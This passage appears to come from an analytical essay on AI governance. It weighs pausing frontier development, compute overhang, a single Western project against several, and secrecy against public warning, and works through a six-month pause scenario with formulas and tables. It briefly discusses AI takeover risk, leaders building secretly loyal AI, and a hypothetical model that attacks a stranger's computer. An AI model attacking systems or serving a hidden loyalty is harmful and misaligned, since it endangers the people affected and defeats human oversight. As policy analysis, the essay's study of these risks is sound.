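Even a government with good estimates of every interval would face trade-offs, because an action that lengthens one interval can shorten another. If a leading company keeps its newest model private, for example, rivals take longer to copy it, but outsiders have less time to act on any danger it reveals.

### Time now or time later

A pause at the frontier gives people more time with today's AI. If developers then make up the lost progress quickly, people get less time with the more capable systems that come afterwards. Suppose a pause adds *x* months now and removes *y* months later, and each month removed would have been *v* times as useful as a month now. The pause is worthwhile if:

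*x* > *v* × *y*

A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guessed that a pause would add six months now but remove three months later. It would break even if the later months were twice as useful. Another commenter thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it. By that estimate, a six-month pause would do more harm than good if it shortened takeoff by more than 18 days.

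The essay makes the best case its two writers could find for a view that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held in 2023. Altman thought the safest path was for human-level AI to arrive soon and for takeoff to be slow. The writers did not work at OpenAI and did not fully accept the view. They agreed that a late, slow takeoff would be better still, but the case for human-level AI arriving soon is that delay makes a slow takeoff less likely. During a slow takeoff, researchers could test safety methods on very capable systems, and governments could write rules for AI they had already seen in use.

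Delay might make takeoff faster by creating a "compute overhang", computing power that developers could use for training but have not yet used. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run triples every year, and a government bans runs larger than today's for two years. When the ban ends, developers can immediately use nine times as much. Without the ban, they would have scaled up to that level over two years and studied the models in between.

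*Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2023) replies that developers would catch up only partly and slowly. A pause would also reduce investment in chip factories, research and staff, which take time to rebuild. The overhang does harm only if developers use it up much faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. If takeoff would have lasted two years without a pause and catching up also takes two years, people lose none of the valuable time near the end.

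The effect of faster progress now also depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, pointed out that companies were still rapidly increasing spending on their largest training runs. If dangerous AI arrives while spending is still rising, faster progress now mainly brings the danger closer, because developers will have plenty of room to scale up further whatever they do today. Faster progress now makes the final stretch more gradual only if dangerous AI arrives after spending has reached its limit. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives even less support to early investment. In that model, investing earlier makes takeoff significantly faster if takeoff begins before investment peaks, and does not change its maximum speed if takeoff begins afterwards.

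Gloor also thought slowing AI too late was worse than slowing it too early, because people who act too early may still be fine, while people who act too late can't recover. A commenter on the essay about OpenAI's view weighed the mistakes differently. The commenter guessed that if takeoff is bound to be fast and alignment is hard, faster development lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. If unused computing power largely determines takeoff speed and alignment is only moderately hard, the commenter guessed that faster development raises the chance from 5% to 50%. On these numbers, anyone who considers the two cases equally likely should favour faster development, but that conclusion depends almost entirely on the 50% guess.

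### Does the argument still hold after the build-out of 2025 and 2026?

The argument for going fast early has become weaker. It treats a large stock of computing hardware as a danger, but Altman went on to build far more of it, as *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out. The build-out also suggests that spending had not reached its limit. If the forecasts of fully automated AI research in 2027 are right, dangerous AI may well arrive while spending is still rising. By Gloor's reasoning, going faster would then bring little benefit.

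Extra time is also more valuable now than it was in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment in the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. People who accepted the 2023 argument because they wanted more time with powerful AI now have such AI to study, which gives them a reason to slow down.

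But the build-out makes a sudden rebound after a pause more plausible. If a government stops training but lets companies keep running existing models, the chips stay in place. Companies could switch them back to training on the day the pause ends.

Ideas can accumulate as well as chips. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future AI. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects of these waits and of a six-week delay to a training run. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting group's model to estimate how much a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence.

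| Measure | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | About 2 months (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days |

The waits add up because they apply to each new model. But they gain much less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A pause on training alone could therefore delay dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the pause. Delaying one training run by six weeks while research continues, for example, would delay them by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

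### A long lead or many projects

A company with a long lead has room to slow down. Several projects at about the same level spread power more widely and give researchers more varied evidence, which is why Kokotajlo counted both competition and diversity among the marks of a slow takeoff. If three companies use different training methods and find the same fault, the fault is probably not specific to one method. But each project is another source of accidents. If each of three projects independently has a 10% chance of releasing a catastrophically dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 27%.

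Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines merging Western developers into one project, an extreme way to lengthen a lead. The developers would no longer race one another, and by pooling their chips they might get further ahead of China and be able to slow down at the crucial time. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try harder to steal the model. Stopping might also be politically difficult for a project founded to beat China.

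A single project would have no competitor with the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Its leaders could more easily build AI secretly loyal to them. The government could write checks and balances into its rules, but officials can drop a rule more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Forethought concluded that it was very unclear whether merging would be good, but guessed that it would probably do more harm than good by concentrating power.

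Supporters of a long lead assume that the leader wants to spend it on safety, will recognise when to do so, and won't use it to seize power. Supporters of several projects assume that nobody can rely on one leader's intentions. They also assume that rivals, perhaps with the help of regulation, will restrain one another more than they push one another to take risks.

A rough calculation shows how good a leader's intentions would have to be. Let *g* be the chance that a leader would use a long lead well. Suppose the outcome is good 70% of the time if it does and 20% of the time if it does not, and that several close competitors would produce a good outcome 50% of the time. The long lead is better if:

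70*g* + 20(1 − *g*) > 50

This requires *g* to be above 60%. Regulation that made competition safer would raise that threshold. If it increased the chance of a good outcome with several projects to 60%, *g* would have to be above 80%.

Anthropic is a current test of this assumption. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can induce others to adopt responsible practices by showing that they are possible, especially if it is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that this encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence too, and that a company could set much the same example from second place. Amodei agrees that it could, though less powerfully.

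In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, given that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a sincere leader may be replaced, or may find it hard to stop just when the company's AI is most profitable.

People could get some of the benefits of both arrangements if an outside authority slowed all projects at once. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said in September that AI development needs to slow down, but that competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way of a coordinated effort.

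### Secrecy or warning

Secrecy protects a lead from copying, but it also hides the signs that would tell outsiders to prepare.

When a company keeps its models private, the public meets new abilities in larger jumps. At the frontier's recent pace of about 16 points a year on Epoch AI's index, models released every three months would be about four points apart. If a company released nothing for a year, its next model would be about 16 points better than its last, and outsiders would have had no intermediate models to study. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives this as a reason to release powerful models, as long as the developer is confident enough that they are safe. But releasing models could also let followers copy them sooner.

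*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the leading companies are not on course to stop a determined state from stealing their models or research secrets. Secrecy could then leave the public uninformed without stopping the rival the company most fears. Parrack wants companies to use the time gained from a slower pace to improve their security.

Some information helps outsiders judge the danger without helping rivals much. A company can report that its model attacked a stranger's computer, for example, without revealing how it trained the model. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring companies to use perhaps 25% of their computing power for safety research and publish almost all the code and results. The rule would give outsiders more evidence and discourage companies from using that computing power to improve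 capabilities, because their rivals would get the results too.

Other evidence is useful to both outsiders and rivals. For such evidence, Amodei proposes embedding independent evaluators inside companies, with roughly the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. They would report incidents and check whether a company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. This arrangement protects the lead better than publication does, but it gives a warning only if the evaluators can pass on what they find. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show that a company can limit what evaluators share. Governments could specify in advance which findings evaluators must report immediately, and to whom.

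### When the same facts favour different actions

People also differ in what they can do with a given amount of time. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a particular world comes about, leaving aside how likely that world is. For work to prevent an AI takeover:

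leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if no takeover happens

For work to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing a coup:

leverage = improvement in the future's value × chance of avoiding takeover

In the 2027 world, the lack of time would make a skilled researcher more valuable and additional money less valuable. Few institutions would have prepared, so a researcher who could start immediately might reduce the risk a lot. A funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the deadline, because new organisations need time to hire and train people.

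| Who is deciding | World in which they have the most leverage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who can start now on preventing takeover | 2027 | Little time for anyone else to learn the work |
| Funders trying to prevent takeover | Around 2035 | More time to build organisations, and perhaps to hire AI researchers |
| People trying to improve a future without takeover | 2045 | A better chance that takeover is avoided |

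Forethought estimated that a future without takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world. In the 2027 world, a few people would be more likely to seize power. In the 2045 world, authoritarian countries would probably have more influence, which lowers the value again.

Suppose reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 40% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world. A researcher who could reduce the risk by two points in the 2027 world and one in the 2035 world has about 1.4 times as much leverage in 2027. A funder who could reduce it by one point in 2027 and two in 2035 has 2.8 times as much leverage in 2035, but should still prepare for 2027 if that world is more than 2.8 times as likely as the 2035 one. The method is more reliable than the particular dates, since Forethought warns that its ranking is fragile and that its estimates might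 have been different on another day.

### A worked choice: should a government require a six-month pause?

Leading participants in the debate disagree about pausing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating.

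Suppose the US government is deciding whether to stop all American companies from improving their frontier models, including those used only internally, for six months. Chinese developers are six months behind and would not pause. A clear warning has just appeared. Without a pause, an American company will have a catastrophically dangerous system in 12 months, and the point of no return will come three months later. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how they change under three versions of the pause.

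| | No pause | Pause, and Chinese developers keep their pace | Pause, and Chinese developers advance at half pace during it | Pause, and American companies later make up four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration window remaining | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months | 14 months |
| Warning interval | 15 months | 21 months | 21 months | 17 months |
| Lead after any catching up | 6 months | None | 3 months | 4 months |

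In the last column, Chinese developers keep their usual pace. Catching up shortens the time to learn but restores much of the lead, so a government has reason both to want it and to avoid it.

If the government needs 18 months to pass and enforce a safety law, the law will be three months late without a pause. With a pause, it will be three months early if companies don't make up any of the lost time, and one month late if they make up four months.

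If a learning round takes three months, the pause allows six rounds instead of four when there is no catching up, but adds no complete round when there is. Getting six rounds also depends on what developers are allowed to do during the pause. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could enforce a temporary pause by making companies use all their computing power to run models for customers. Compliance would be easy to check, but developers could not retrain a model to find out whether a fix works. A pause meant to help them learn should allow retraining that does not make models more capable.

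The effect on research also depends on what would otherwise have happened to the lead. Let *c* be the months lost to catching up, *l* the months of lead lost, and *p* the chance that companies would have spent that lead on safety work later. If a later month is worth *v* months now, the gain in research time, measured in months at today's usefulness, is:

6 − *v* × (*c* + *p* × *l*)

The next table shows when this is positive.

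| Value of a later month | Chinese developers keep their pace | Chinese developers advance at half pace | American companies make up four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month now | Unless *p* is 100% | Always | Unless *p* is 100% |
| 3 months now | If *p* is below 33% | If *p* is below 67% | Never |
| 10 months now | If *p* is below 10% | If *p* is below 20% | Never |

Greenblatt and Larsen's rough formula for safety research gives some idea of *v*. If AI now makes AI research 1.7 times as fast and will make it five to 100 times as fast at their recommended stopping point, a month then would be worth about two to 12 months today. A pause followed by rapid catch-up would therefore probably waste time. The government could reduce this risk by limiting research as well as training, and by lifting the limits gradually.

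If it can prevent most of the catching up, the decision depends mainly on *p*. Losing a lead that companies would have used to race further does little harm to safety. *AI 2040* describes a race as the most likely path, and Anthropic's firm commitments to delay depend on what its rivals do. Both are reasons to think *p* is low.

The government may also value the lead for national security. Parrack argues that the United States could spare some of it, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. An American company might have 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart and do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, it could rebuild its lead after a pause. But open-weight Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier despite this advantage, so the lead might not grow back unless American companies also stop rivals from copying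 them.

If China agreed to pause too, the United States would keep its full six-month lead, and even a high *p* would not be a reason to avoid the pause. Without such an agreement, a government should require the pause now if it expects its companies to race. If it has good reason to trust them to stop later, when AI can do much more of the safety research, it should save the lead for a pause then.
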